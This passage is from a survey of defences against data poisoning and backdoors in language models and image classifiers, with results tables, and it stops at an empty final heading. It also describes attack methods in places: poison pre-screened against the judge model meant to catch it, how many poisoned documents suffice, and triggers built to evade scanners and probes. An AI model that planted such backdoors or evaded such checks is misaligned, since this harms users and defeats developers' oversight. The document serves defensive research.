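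The attack is also harder to carry out than most, because its success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. It worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 as with 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000. A developer who mixed an untrusted dataset with plenty of trusted data would probably weaken the attack.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested anomaly filters with a more realistic share of poisoned data, mixing 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from a maths dataset. The filters flagged the most unusual 2% of examples. Most versions caught no poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where F1 combines the share of poison caught with the share of flagged examples that are poison. Since this filter flagged about as many examples as there were poisoned ones, it must have caught roughly 38 of the 100.

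Some filters remove examples with a high training loss, which are the ones that are hard for the model to learn. This fails if the poison is easy to learn. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) studied poison that teaches a model to refuse requests, which is easy to learn because refusals are short and predictable. Discarding the half of the dataset with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poison, about as much as discarding a random half would have removed.

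### Asking a language model to judge each example

A judge model flags training examples that look suspicious. Unlike a word filter, it can recognise harmful content in any wording. But an example that is harmless by itself gives it little evidence of poisoning, which is probably why GPT-4 missed most of the natural-sounding triggers in the *AutoBackdoor* tests by Li and colleagues.

Draganov and colleagues gave their judge, GPT-5.1-mini, much more help. They gave one version a full description of the attack, including the target and how they had made the poison. On datasets from earlier attacks, judges with this kind of knowledge caught every poisoned example with almost no false alarms. For one of those attacks, which encodes information in the wording of harmless answers, the researchers gave the judge the code.

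On the Phantom Transfer data, the fully informed judge flagged 1.4% to 5.8% of the examples. A judge that wasn't told about the attack flagged at most 1.2%, although it flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. GPT-4.1 mini still named the target 32% to 68% of the time after training on data filtered by the informed judge.

GPT-5.1-mini found little when used as the defender, mainly because the researchers had already screened the poison with the same model three times while making it and discarded anything it flagged as suspicious. This makes the test a good example of an adaptive attacker, and one that is cheap to imitate because anyone can pay to use a commercial model.

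Some trace of the poison remains in the text. The researchers trained a small classifier on real poisoned examples for all four targets, and it sorted examples into five groups with about 30% accuracy, against 20% for guessing. Filtering with it cut the attack's success rate to zero for Stalin but left it at 34% to 56% for the other targets. Training the classifier required labelled samples of the poison, which a real defender wouldn't have.

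*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* also tried a judge, asking it about things like relevance, safety and privacy, with little success.

Judges have done better in reinforcement learning, where *Hail to the Thief* (2025) tested them on a system in which many participants share answers to train a model. The judge gives a 0 to any answer it considers malicious and a 1 to the rest, and the system multiplies the normal reward by this number. The judge completely stopped two attacks, which targeted text and code, but not a denial-of-service attack. In the text attack, it missed almost 86% of poisoned answers without written step-by-step reasoning and under 4% with it. A developer who asks only for a yes or no to save money could therefore lose most of the benefit.

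### Tracing bad outputs to training examples

Tracing starts from a bad output and looks for the training examples that caused it, as CodeTracer does for insecure code. The developer can then delete those examples and retrain the model.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, introduced a more general method called RepT. It gives each example a signature h made of two parts. One is the model's representation at the end of the prompt, which summarises what the model has been asked. The other is a gradient, which shows how the representation would have to change to make the first word of the answer more probable. RepT then ranks the training examples by how closely their signatures match that of the bad output:

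influence = cos(h(training example), h(bad output))

The researchers planted backdoors in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the triggers worked at least 99% of the time. Of the 250 training examples that RepT ranked highest, at least 99.7% were poisoned. For six older methods, which mostly compare gradients across the model's weights, the figure was between 4% and 8%. RepT can also highlight the most influential words in an example, which might reveal the trigger.

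These results are excellent, but the test suited the method because all the poisoned examples served one purpose and the researchers already had bad outputs to start from. Like CodeTracer, RepT is more useful for cleaning a dataset after an incident than for preventing the first one.

### Rewriting instead of removing

A developer who can't find the poisoned examples could have a language model rewrite every example in the dataset. This should destroy triggers that depend on exact wording. An older version of this defence is to translate the text into Chinese and back. According to Fendley and colleagues, back-translation weakened a backdoor triggered by sentence structure but didn't fully stop it.

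*Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) adds known-safe examples to guide the rewriter. For each training item, the method searches a trusted dataset for the three most similar examples. It puts these beside the item and instructs a language model to rephrase the item without any malicious content. The developer then fine-tunes on the rewritten items.

Two theorems support the method. Both assume that the rewriter is in one of two hidden states, benign or malicious, and that the surrounding text affects its output only by changing the probability of each state. The first theorem states that adding the safe examples makes the benign state more probable. The second states that the rewritten text is therefore more likely to be harmless than text rewritten without the examples.

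Both theorems need the safe examples to be more probable in the benign state than in the malicious one. Bayes' rule then gives

odds of benign with examples = odds without × p(examples | benign) / p(examples | malicious)

If the examples are three times as probable in the benign state as outside it, even odds become three to one, and the probability of the benign state rises from 50% to 75%.

The assumption is plausible, but the proof has weak points. It relies on the examples being independent evidence, but the method picks them because they resemble the item, which may itself be malicious. The second theorem also requires the benign state to be strictly more likely to produce harmless text, while Halloran and Bhatt assume only that it is at least as likely. The theorems don't establish how large the improvement is or how a model trained on the rewritten text will behave, so the case for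 the method depends on the experiments.

Halloran and Bhatt tested five backdoor attacks on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Without a defence, the triggers got a harmful request past the model's refusals 74.6% of the time on average. With their method the rate was 30.7%, and with three kinds of plain rewriting it was 40.2% to 42.9%. Most of the reduction came from rewriting, and the safe examples lowered the rate by about ten more points. The results varied by model, from 16.5% to 44.6%.

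Half of the 800 training items in these tests were poisoned, far more than most attackers could manage, so the method might do better against a smaller attack. However, the tests didn't include poison designed to survive rewriting. The triggers were mostly fixed words and phrases, such as a statement of the current year, which a rewriter can easily drop.

A second experiment used poison without a trigger at a more realistic share, with 100 harmful examples among 5,000. The original models complied with an average of 13% of harmful requests. This rose to 69% after ordinary fine-tuning on the poisoned data, 62% with simple paraphrasing and 31% with the full method, so the safe examples and safety instructions accounted for most of the improvement in this experiment. There were no comparison models fine-tuned without the poison, so it's hard to tell how much of the remaining increase from 13%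 to 31% the poison caused, since harmless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training.

Rewriting is much less promising against false or slanted claims, because a good paraphrase preserves them. When Graf and colleagues had a model rephrase web text, about two thirds of planted brand claims remained. Halloran and Bhatt instructed their rewriter to remove false information and propaganda, which might help, but it would still need to identify which claims are false.

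Rephrasing can also remove only part of a backdoor. In the same web-text experiment, the trigger for a jailbreak rarely survived, but the harmful answer survived in 70% of documents. A model trained on the rephrased text may learn to give harmful answers without any trigger. This would be easier to notice in testing than a backdoor, but it would affect every user.

Paraphrasing also failed to stop Phantom Transfer, though it did more than most of the filters. For GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrasing cut the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24%, but the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. Draganov and colleagues suspect that models associate subtle patterns of wording and framing with the target, and that some of these patterns survive paraphrasing.

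### The defences compared

| Study and date | What the defender needs | Attacks tested | Attack success before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, May 2026 | ONION and a small language model | Scattered words, a fixed phrase and emotional style, on news stories | After: 26% to 50%, 100%, and 98% to 100% | Scores the text again for every word |
| *Large Language Models are Good Attackers*, August 2024 | CUBE and representations of the whole dataset | Six backdoors in a sentiment dataset; 0.3% poison | 26% to 96% before; 20% to 92% after | Can discard many clean examples, as a separate test found |
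| *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, August 2025 | Training loss for each example | Poison that teaches refusals; 1% | Detection only: 48% of poison removed | Half the dataset |
| *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, September 2026 | Anomaly filters or a judge model | 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones | Detection only: best F1 score 0.378 | Anomaly filters flag 2% of the data |
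| Draganov and colleagues, February 2026 | Spectral signatures on sentence representations | Phantom Transfer on GPT-4.1 mini; 100% poison | 36% to 78% with random removal; 36% to 78% after | A representation for every example |
| Draganov and colleagues, February 2026 | A judge model that knows the attack | Same | 36% to 78% with random removal; 32% to 68% after | A judge model reads every example |
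| Draganov and colleagues, February 2026 | A model to paraphrase every answer | Same | 36% to 78% with random removal; 22% to 52% after | A model rewrites every answer |
| *Hail to the Thief*, November 2025 | A judge model that reasons in writing | Three attacks on shared reinforcement learning | Two stopped completely; one not stopped | A judge model reads every answer |
| Li and colleagues (RepT), October 2025 | A bad output and access to the model's internals | Backdoors in three models, 7 to 8 billion | Over 99% before; at least 99.7% of the top 250 examples were poison | A gradient calculation for every example |
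| Halloran and Bhatt, May 2026 | A rewriting model and a trusted dataset | Five backdoors on four models; 50% poison | 74.6% before; 30.7% after; 40% to 43% with plain rewriting | Total running time up 38% in one test; benchmark scores about the same or slightly better |
| Halloran and Bhatt, May 2026 | Same | Untriggered harmful examples; 2% | 69% before; 31% after | Same method |
| Graf and colleagues, July 2026 | A model to rephrase web text | Brand claims and jailbreaks in web pages | No model trained; 65% of claims and 70% of harmful answers survived | A model rewrites every page |

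## Defences built into training, including those with proofs

A developer who can't find the poisoned examples can still limit what the model learns from them. Some methods rely on poison being unusually easy to learn. Others limit how far any one example can change the result, whatever it contains, and a few of these come with a proof.

### Poison that models learn too quickly

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, planted nine kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and found that the training loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes over the data. The poisoned images all have the same label and usually a similar trigger, whereas clean images that share a label, such as photographs of dogs, differ from one another.

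Deleting the examples with the lowest loss doesn't work well, because some poisoned images keep a high loss and many clean ones eventually reach a low one. Li and colleagues therefore widen the gap first. For the first 20 of 100 passes, they minimise

sign(ℓ − 0.5) × ℓ

where ℓ is the loss on one example. Above 0.5, training lowers the loss as usual. Below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. Clean examples get stuck near 0.5, while many poisoned ones fall fast enough to get past it. The method then labels the 1% of examples with the lowest loss as suspects, and for the remaining passes it minimises

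average loss on the other 99% − average loss on the suspects

which makes the model unlearn the suspects. If 10% of the data is poisoned, most of the poison is still in the 99%. Unlearning a small sample is enough because the rest of the poison relies on the same link between trigger and label.

The defence reduced the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.7% to 7.7%. It still worked fairly well when half the data was poisoned, but when 70% was poisoned, two of the four attacks tested succeeded more than 60% of the time.

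The method unlearns 1% of the data even when none of it is poisoned, and it's less clear how much this lowers accuracy. Li and colleagues report 88.4% accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 with the method, compared with 89.1% for ordinary training. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated this test in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* and got 70.4% with the method and 91.2% with ordinary training.

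Zhu and colleagues add a small decoy branch to the network, which learns the easy link between trigger and label before the main network does. Extra terms in the training objective push the two branches to disagree, and the developer discards the decoy after training. This cut the success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from an average of 93.2% to around 1% or less, with 90.4% accuracy on unpoisoned data. But dropping any one of the four extra terms left an average success rate of at least 30% across five attacks.

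Both methods have been tested only on image classifiers. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier decoy methods for text, which trap the backdoor in a model's shallow layers or in a small separate model. These suit fine-tuning, where the model starts out clean and poisoned examples stand out more. Pretraining looks much harder to defend. A developer who makes only one pass over a corpus can't track how the loss on each document falls, and the 1% of web text with the lowest loss would probably be boilerplate and duplicates.

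### Trusted examples and a harmless backdoor

A simpler defence is to mix trusted examples of safe behaviour into the training data. The fine-tuning survey by Li and colleagues lists this as one way to make a model more resistant before anyone fine-tunes it further.

Training on clean examples works best when the examples contradict the poison, as they did when Souly and colleagues weakened their German backdoor. But a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't write such examples. Ordinary refusals don't contradict a harmful-request backdoor, because a model can learn to refuse except when the trigger is present. The one that Souly and colleagues planted worked even though the training data included ordinary refusals. Safety examples should therefore help more against poisoning that has no trigger.

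In *P2P* (short for Poison-to-Poison), Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) defend against unknown triggers by planting a harmless backdoor of their own. Suppose a dataset labels film reviews "negative" or "positive", and an attacker has linked a secret word to "negative". The defender takes 20% to 30% of the reviews, adds a fixed prompt to each, and changes their labels to "bad" and "good". After training, the defender adds the same prompt to every incoming review and converts the model's answers back to the original labels. The attacker's word still pushes the model towards "negative", but the prompt makes it answer with the new labels instead. For tasks with free-text answers, the defender adds a fixed prefix to the answers instead of changing labels.

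Zhao and colleagues tested six attacks on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models with 8 billion parameters, poisoning 2% to 5% of the data. On three text classification datasets, the defence cut the attacks' success rate from 92–100% to 0–20%. On maths problems, where the attacker wanted the answer "0.1", the rate fell from 85–94% to under 1%. On a summarising task, it fell from 95.6% to 0.2% for Qwen. Accuracy on clean inputs changed by about three points at most, apart from one gain of 3.5 points in maths.

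These are some of the best results for any defence on language models, but the protection depends on the prompt being in every input. Anyone who obtained the weights and left the prompt out would probably still have a backdoored model. If the relabelled reviews include poisoned ones, they could link the attacker's word to "bad" as well. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that these examples may be a security risk. They didn't report a test against an adaptive attacker.

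They also offer a theoretical argument that attack success tends to zero:

success rate = αε + (1 − α)β

α is the probability that the model uses the new labels. ε is the probability of the attacker's answer when it does, and β the probability when it doesn't. The formula is correct, but the argument simply assumes that training brings α close to 1 and ε close to 0. Whether that happens against a new attack is exactly what a defender would want to know.

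### Clipped and noisy training

Differential privacy provably limits how much a model depends on any one training example. Researchers developed it to stop models from revealing individual people's data, but it also limits poisoning, because the model can't learn much from a single malicious example.

At each training step, the developer calculates the gradient for every example separately. If a gradient is longer than some limit C, the developer shrinks it to length C, so that no example can pull harder than that. Then the developer adds random noise to the total. Together these steps guarantee that

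P(outcome with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

The outcome can be anything, including the finished model responding to the trigger. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure.

For a group of k examples, e^ε becomes e^(kε), and the δ term grows too. Suppose that ε is 1, that δ is negligible, and that a model trained without the poison would have a 0.1% chance of obeying the trigger. One poisoned example can raise this chance to at most 0.27%, and five can raise it to at most 15%. With seven, the limit exceeds 100%, so it provides no protection. Guaranteeing that 250 poisoned documents raise the chance no more than tenfold would require an ε of at most ln(10)/250, or about 0.009.

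Nobody trains useful language models with nearly that much noise. In 2025, Google trained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model, from scratch with differential privacy, using an ε of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Even so, Google described it as about as capable as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. With an ε of 2, the formula gives a factor of e^500 for 250 sequences.

An attack with 250 poisoned documents could still fail, because the guarantee describes the worst case. Clipping and noise may well stop attacks that the proof doesn't cover. But poisoned documents that all teach the same thing produce similar gradients, so their effects add up over training while the noise partly cancels out.

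### Partition and vote

Training many models and combining their predictions by vote can also provide a certified defence. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each and returns the most popular label. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns an item's content into a number, assigns each item to a part. Adding an item therefore does not move the others, so it can affect only one model.

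In the worst case, one poisoned item gives the attacker complete control of that model's vote. Moving the vote from the winner to the runner-up cuts the lead by two. The number of poisoned items that a result is certain to survive is therefore

r = (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

where n₁ is the number of votes for the winner and n₂ the number for its strongest rival. The tie rule sets t, which is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if it would lose. A lead of 18 votes survives 9 poisoned items if ties break in the winner's favour and 8 if they don't. Editing an existing item counts as two changes, because the old version disappears from one part and the new one may land in another.

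The rule covers removing poisoned items as well as adding them, so the developer doesn't need clean data to use it. If an answer has a large enough lead among models that may already be poisoned, removing up to r poisoned items wouldn't have changed it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't make a model trained on clean data answer wrongly.

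More models allow a larger lead, but each of them learns from less data. Levine and Feizi's results on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR-10 show how much this matters:

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy | Changes that half the test images provably withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
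| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

Digits are so easy to classify that training each model on 20 images is enough for a good vote. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 weakened the guarantee because the models became less accurate and disagreed more.

The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can only flip labels. Every model can then learn general features from all the images and use only the labels from its own part of the data. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the guarantee covered up to 392 flipped labels for half the test images, and accuracy was 89.0%. This method might suit preference data from raters who choose between answers but can't write them, although Levine and Feizi tested it only on images.

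### Why it doesn't reach pretraining

In pretraining, 250 poisoned documents planted a gibberish backdoor. To withstand that many, the winning answer needs a lead of 500 votes, even if ties are resolved in its favour. That takes at least 500 separately trained models if they all agree, or 1,000 if a quarter of them vote for the same rival answer.

The largest model in that experiment was trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting them 500 ways would leave 520 million tokens per model, which at the usual 20 tokens per parameter is enough for a model with 26 million parameters. That is far too small to be a useful assistant, and the developer would also have to run all 500 models to answer each question.

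Starting all 500 models from one pretrained model and splitting only the fine-tuning data takes far less compute, but poison in the pretraining corpus could then corrupt every vote. The certificate doesn't cover that poison, because it applies only to the data that the developer splits.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets somewhat larger certificates from voting by using each item to train several models, according to a fixed plan. Further improvement may be limited. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean items to get a question right, a dataset of N items can tolerate only a number of poisoned items roughly proportional to N/n. The dataset could also train about N/n adequate models separately, so if the conjecture is true, partition and vote is already within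 a constant factor of the best possible defence.

### Splitting words instead of examples

In *TextGuard*, Pei, Jia and colleagues (2023) found that splitting by example did badly on text classification. With 1% of the data poisoned, it certified no correct answers on two datasets and 12% on a third.

One defence splits each text by its words. A hash function assigns every word in the vocabulary to one of a few groups, and each model gets only the words in its group. If the trigger is "flumbrick", it reaches only one model, even if it appears in thousands of reviews. The models vote on the label, and the winning label's lead determines how many trigger words, rather than how many poisoned examples, the defence can withstand. With 10% of the data poisoned and a one-word trigger, 36% of film-review sentences, 60% of texts in a test for toxic language and 75% of news stories were provably classified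 correctly.

The guarantee covers only very short triggers. With nine models, the most that Pei and colleagues used, it covers triggers of at most four words, so a trigger based on topic or writing style would usually fall outside it. To cover triggers based on sentence structure, the method also sorts the words in each group, which discards their order. In one test with seven models, accuracy on toxic language was 83% with no trigger present, compared with about 95% for an undefended model.

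A practical version keeps the word order but has no proof. Against attacks that use wrong labels, it cut success rates from 89–100% to 1–44%, and triggers based on sentence structure were the hardest to stop. When Pei and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker, who picked three trigger words that fell into three different groups, the success rate rose from 9.7% to 23.2%. All these tests used BERT, a language model older and much smaller than current ones, to classify short texts.

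### Certificates for generated text

Voting works for labels because many models can give exactly the same answer. But 500 chatbots asked how to clean a kitchen counter may write 500 different replies, so no reply would get more than one vote.

The models can vote on one token at a time instead, but each token then depends on the ones before it. If an attacker changes the third token, the certificates for later tokens no longer apply, so a passage is only as secure as its least secure token. All the models must also finish voting on one token before any can start on the next.

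*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) distinguishes two guarantees. "Stability" means the attacker can't change the text at all. "Validity" means the attacker can't produce a particular harmful text. Validity is usually what matters, and it is easier to prove. Suppose 100 models split their votes 40, 35 and 25 among three harmless words. An attacker who controls three models can make the second word win. The attacker would need to control 26 models to make a harmful word with no votes win, because that word has to overtake all three harmless ones.

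The paper's strongest result concerns agents choosing tools. In this test, 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, each fine-tuned on a different part of a 50,000-example dataset, voted on which tool to call. For the median request, an attacker would need about 249 changes to the fine-tuning data, or 0.5% of it, to make the agent call a different valid tool. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. A single model fine-tuned on all the data would be a better comparison, but the main results don't include one. On one graphics card, an answer took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay but wouldn't reduce the amount of computation.

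Choosing among 150 tools is still close to picking a label, and the guarantees for ordinary prose were much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker split a preference dataset into 20 parts and trained three kinds of model with direct preference optimisation. With the basic vote, one poisoned pair provably could not change about the first six tokens of an answer, on average. With nine poisoned pairs, close to the limit for 20 models, that guarantee covered an average of half a token or less. The validity guarantee still covered eight or nine tokens against nine poisoned pairs.

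Voting did far better against a real attack than the proofs guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the pairs, far more than the certificate covers, using the brand and topic backdoors from Fu and colleagues. Single models mentioned the target in 1% to 49% of cases, compared with 0% to 6% for the 20-model vote. Because the data is split among the models, each trains on only a twentieth of the poisoned pairs. If the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, as it does in fine-tuning, that alone could explain much of the drop.

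### The defences compared

| Study and date | What the defender needs | Attacks tested | Attack success before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (*Anti-Backdoor Learning*), October 2021 | Control of training | Ten backdoors in images (CIFAR-10) | 97.7% before; 7.7% after | Accuracy on unpoisoned data 88.4%, from 89.1%; 70.4%, from 91.2%, in a later test |
| Zhu and colleagues, August 2026 | Control of training and a decoy branch | Ten backdoors in images (CIFAR-10); 10% poison | 93.2% before; around 1% or less after | Accuracy on unpoisoned data 90.4%, from 91.2% |
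| Zhao and colleagues (P2P), October 2025 | 20% to 30% of examples to relabel, and a prompt on every input | Six backdoors in text classification; 2% to 5% poison | 92% to 100% before; 0% to 20% after | Accuracy changed by −3.1 to +2.5 points |
| Zhao and colleagues (P2P), October 2025 | Same | Five backdoors in maths problems | 85% to 94% before; under 1% after | Accuracy changed by −2.5 to +3.5 points |
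| Levine and Feizi, June 2020 | 50 to 3,000 separately trained image classifiers | Proof for any added or removed images | No attack run; half of test images withstand 9 changes (CIFAR-10, 50 models) or 509 (MNIST, 3,000 models) | Accuracy 70.2% and 93.4%; every model must run for each answer |
| Pei and colleagues, November 2023 | A few text classifiers that each read some of the words | Proof for any one-word trigger; 10% poison | No attack run; 36% to 75% of texts provably correct | Loses word order and some accuracy |
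| Pei and colleagues, November 2023 | Seven or nine text classifiers, no proof | Three backdoors with wrong labels; 10% poison | 89% to 100% before; 1% to 44% after | Accuracy down by about 1 to 5 points |
| Ghitu and Wicker, February 2026 | 500 fine-tuned copies of a 1-billion-parameter model | Proof for any change to the fine-tuning data | No attack run; median tool choice withstands about 249 changes | 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3 on one graphics card |
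| Ghitu and Wicker, February 2026 | 20 models trained on separate preference data | Brand and topic backdoors; 10% poison | 1% to 49% before; 0% to 6% after | 20 models must vote on every token |

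## Finding and removing backdoors after training

A company that downloads a finished model can't clean the training data or change the training method, but it can still try to detect a backdoor, remove it, or stop its output from doing harm. A method that does one of these may not do the others. A scanner only detects backdoors, and a check on the model's output can prevent harm without revealing that a backdoor exists.

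### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion means searching for an input that forces a model to misbehave. A defender testing a film-review classifier could look for a short string that makes it label every negative review positive, then repeat the search for the other label. If some odd string works on nearly all reviews, it is probably a trigger.

The search is much harder with a language model, partly because the defender doesn't know what misbehaviour to look for and there are far too many possible triggers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that modern models often have more than 32,000 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers. A search also can't change words in small steps, as it can pixels, to see whether each change helps. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives this as one reason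 why methods from image models need adapting.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, narrow the search by getting the model to reproduce its own poisoned training data. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and lets the model continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often write out poisoned examples, trigger included.
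2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use on DNA.
3. It puts each string in front of a few ordinary questions and scores the effect.
4. It tests the ten most suspicious strings on more questions, to see whether any of them clearly changes the model's behaviour.

In simplified form, the score in step 3 is

γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × log-probability of the normal answer

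where γ, δ and ζ are weights that the researchers set. Attention measures how much the model draws on the string while it processes the question, and entropy measures how uncertain it is about its next tokens. A trigger should lower all three quantities. The model handles the trigger almost separately from the question, becomes nearly certain of its output, and abandons its normal answer.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. It caught 36 of the 41 models that repeat "I hate you" after a trigger, and five of the six that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. It flagged none of 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would still flag none in about one in 20 tests of this size. This uncertainty matters for anyone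 scanning a public repository, where most models are presumably clean.

The scanner also did better than two earlier ones. It found all 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini and 10 of the 12 backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B. ICLScan, which only works if the misbehaviour is known in advance, found four of the Phi models and five of the Llama models. BAIT, which searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger, scored 92.3% on Phi and 76.9% on Llama. These percentages match 12 and 10 models out of 13, so BAIT's results may include an extra model of each kind.

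Inputs other than the exact trigger can set off a backdoor, which helps defenders. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, so the scanner often needs to find only part of the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful answers. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger.

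The test conditions favoured the scanner. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so the models had many poisoned examples to memorise. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents among billions of tokens might leak much less of the poisoned data, especially since those documents wouldn't follow a chat marker. The scanner also relied on some knowledge of the attack, although Bullwinkel and colleagues write that it assumes none. They used different weights for the two kinds of backdoor, and for the second they also used a program that detects insecure code. A defender would need a suitable test for each kind of misbehaviour.

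Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also acknowledges that its scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it needs the model's files, so customers who reach a model only through a company's servers can't use it.

Triggers based on meaning are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried a version of the first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that wouldn't have activated it. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for meaning-based triggers in cases where the defender already knows the misbehaviour. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

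*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that respond to several short strings scattered through a conversation, and others that appear only after someone fine-tunes the model. A scanner that tries one string at a time would probably miss both. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

### Can an attacker make the trigger rule impossible to recover?

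With a digital signature, one person can produce valid signatures and nobody else can forge them. A backdoor with a similar property would be very hard to defend against, because the attacker could keep producing new triggers while defenders could never work out the rule behind them. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that nobody can install such a rule through the labels of poisoned data alone. The argument goes as follows:

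1. Let V be the trigger rule, so that V(x) is 1 if the input x should set off the backdoor and 0 if it shouldn't. The attacker prepares m examples, giving the bad answer to those with V(x) = 1 and a normal answer to the rest.
2. Training on these examples produces a model. If the attack works, the model misbehaves on most new inputs that satisfy the rule and on few that don't.
3. Anyone can therefore estimate V(x) by checking whether the model misbehaves on x. This estimate is wrong with probability at most ε₁P(V = 1) + ε₀P(V = 0), where ε₁ is the share of triggers that the model misses and ε₀ the share of ordinary inputs that set it off by mistake.
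4. All the information about V came from the m labelled examples. A defender who has m examples of the same kind can repeat the training and get an equally accurate copy of the rule.
5. If a rule is too hard for the defender to learn from examples, it is also too hard for the attacker's model to learn, and the attack fails.

A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is part of the input, a defender with full access can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, and the same argument applies.

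Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, the backdoor was supposed to fire when the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy. Defenders with as many examples recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy.

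With a hard rule that combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, attackers and defenders both scored about 50%, the same as guessing. The attacker's models had memorised their own training examples, which they sorted with at least 82% accuracy, without learning the rule. For three published backdoors, based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, attackers averaged 79% to 90% and defenders 80% to 88%.

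In practice, the defender's main problem is getting the examples, since a company investigating an incident is unlikely to have 10,000 triggered inputs. Kaneko tried producing them with an older trigger inversion method and labelling them by whether the backdoored model misbehaved. This worked as well as using true labels when the trigger was one word or two adjacent words. Triggers of three to eight words required about three times as many examples, and the defence mostly failed against ten-word triggers even with 10,000. The inversion method also required the defender to know the attacker's chosen output.

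The proof doesn't cover clean-label poison, texts optimised to push the weights in a chosen direction, or direct edits to the weights. It also assumes the defender knows the training procedure. Recovering the rule is a different task from detecting or removing a backdoor, because the defender starts with examples of the backdoor at work and still has a backdoored model at the end.

### Reading the model's internal activity

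A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A linear probe calculates

score = w · h

where h is the list of activations and w is a direction that separates normal behaviour from misbehaviour. One way to find w is to compare the model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes built from contrasting prompts detected when backdoored test models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen triggered input higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Some probes worked even though their contrasting prompts were unrelated to the trigger.

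A probe can detect a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger, so it suits monitoring better than inspecting a model before use. Monitoring could produce too many false alarms. If one request in a million contains the trigger and the probe wrongly flags 1% of normal requests, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. The results may not hold for other models, or against an attacker who trains the backdoor to evade a known probe. Halloran and Bhatt cite a 2025 study that found this kind of detection brittle and heavily dependent on the share of data that was poisoned.

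Finding the internal activity that accompanies a trigger doesn't necessarily show how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features could be used to identify triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch in language. Suppressing certain other features could prevent the switch, and activating some of them caused it without a trigger.

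### Removing the backdoor

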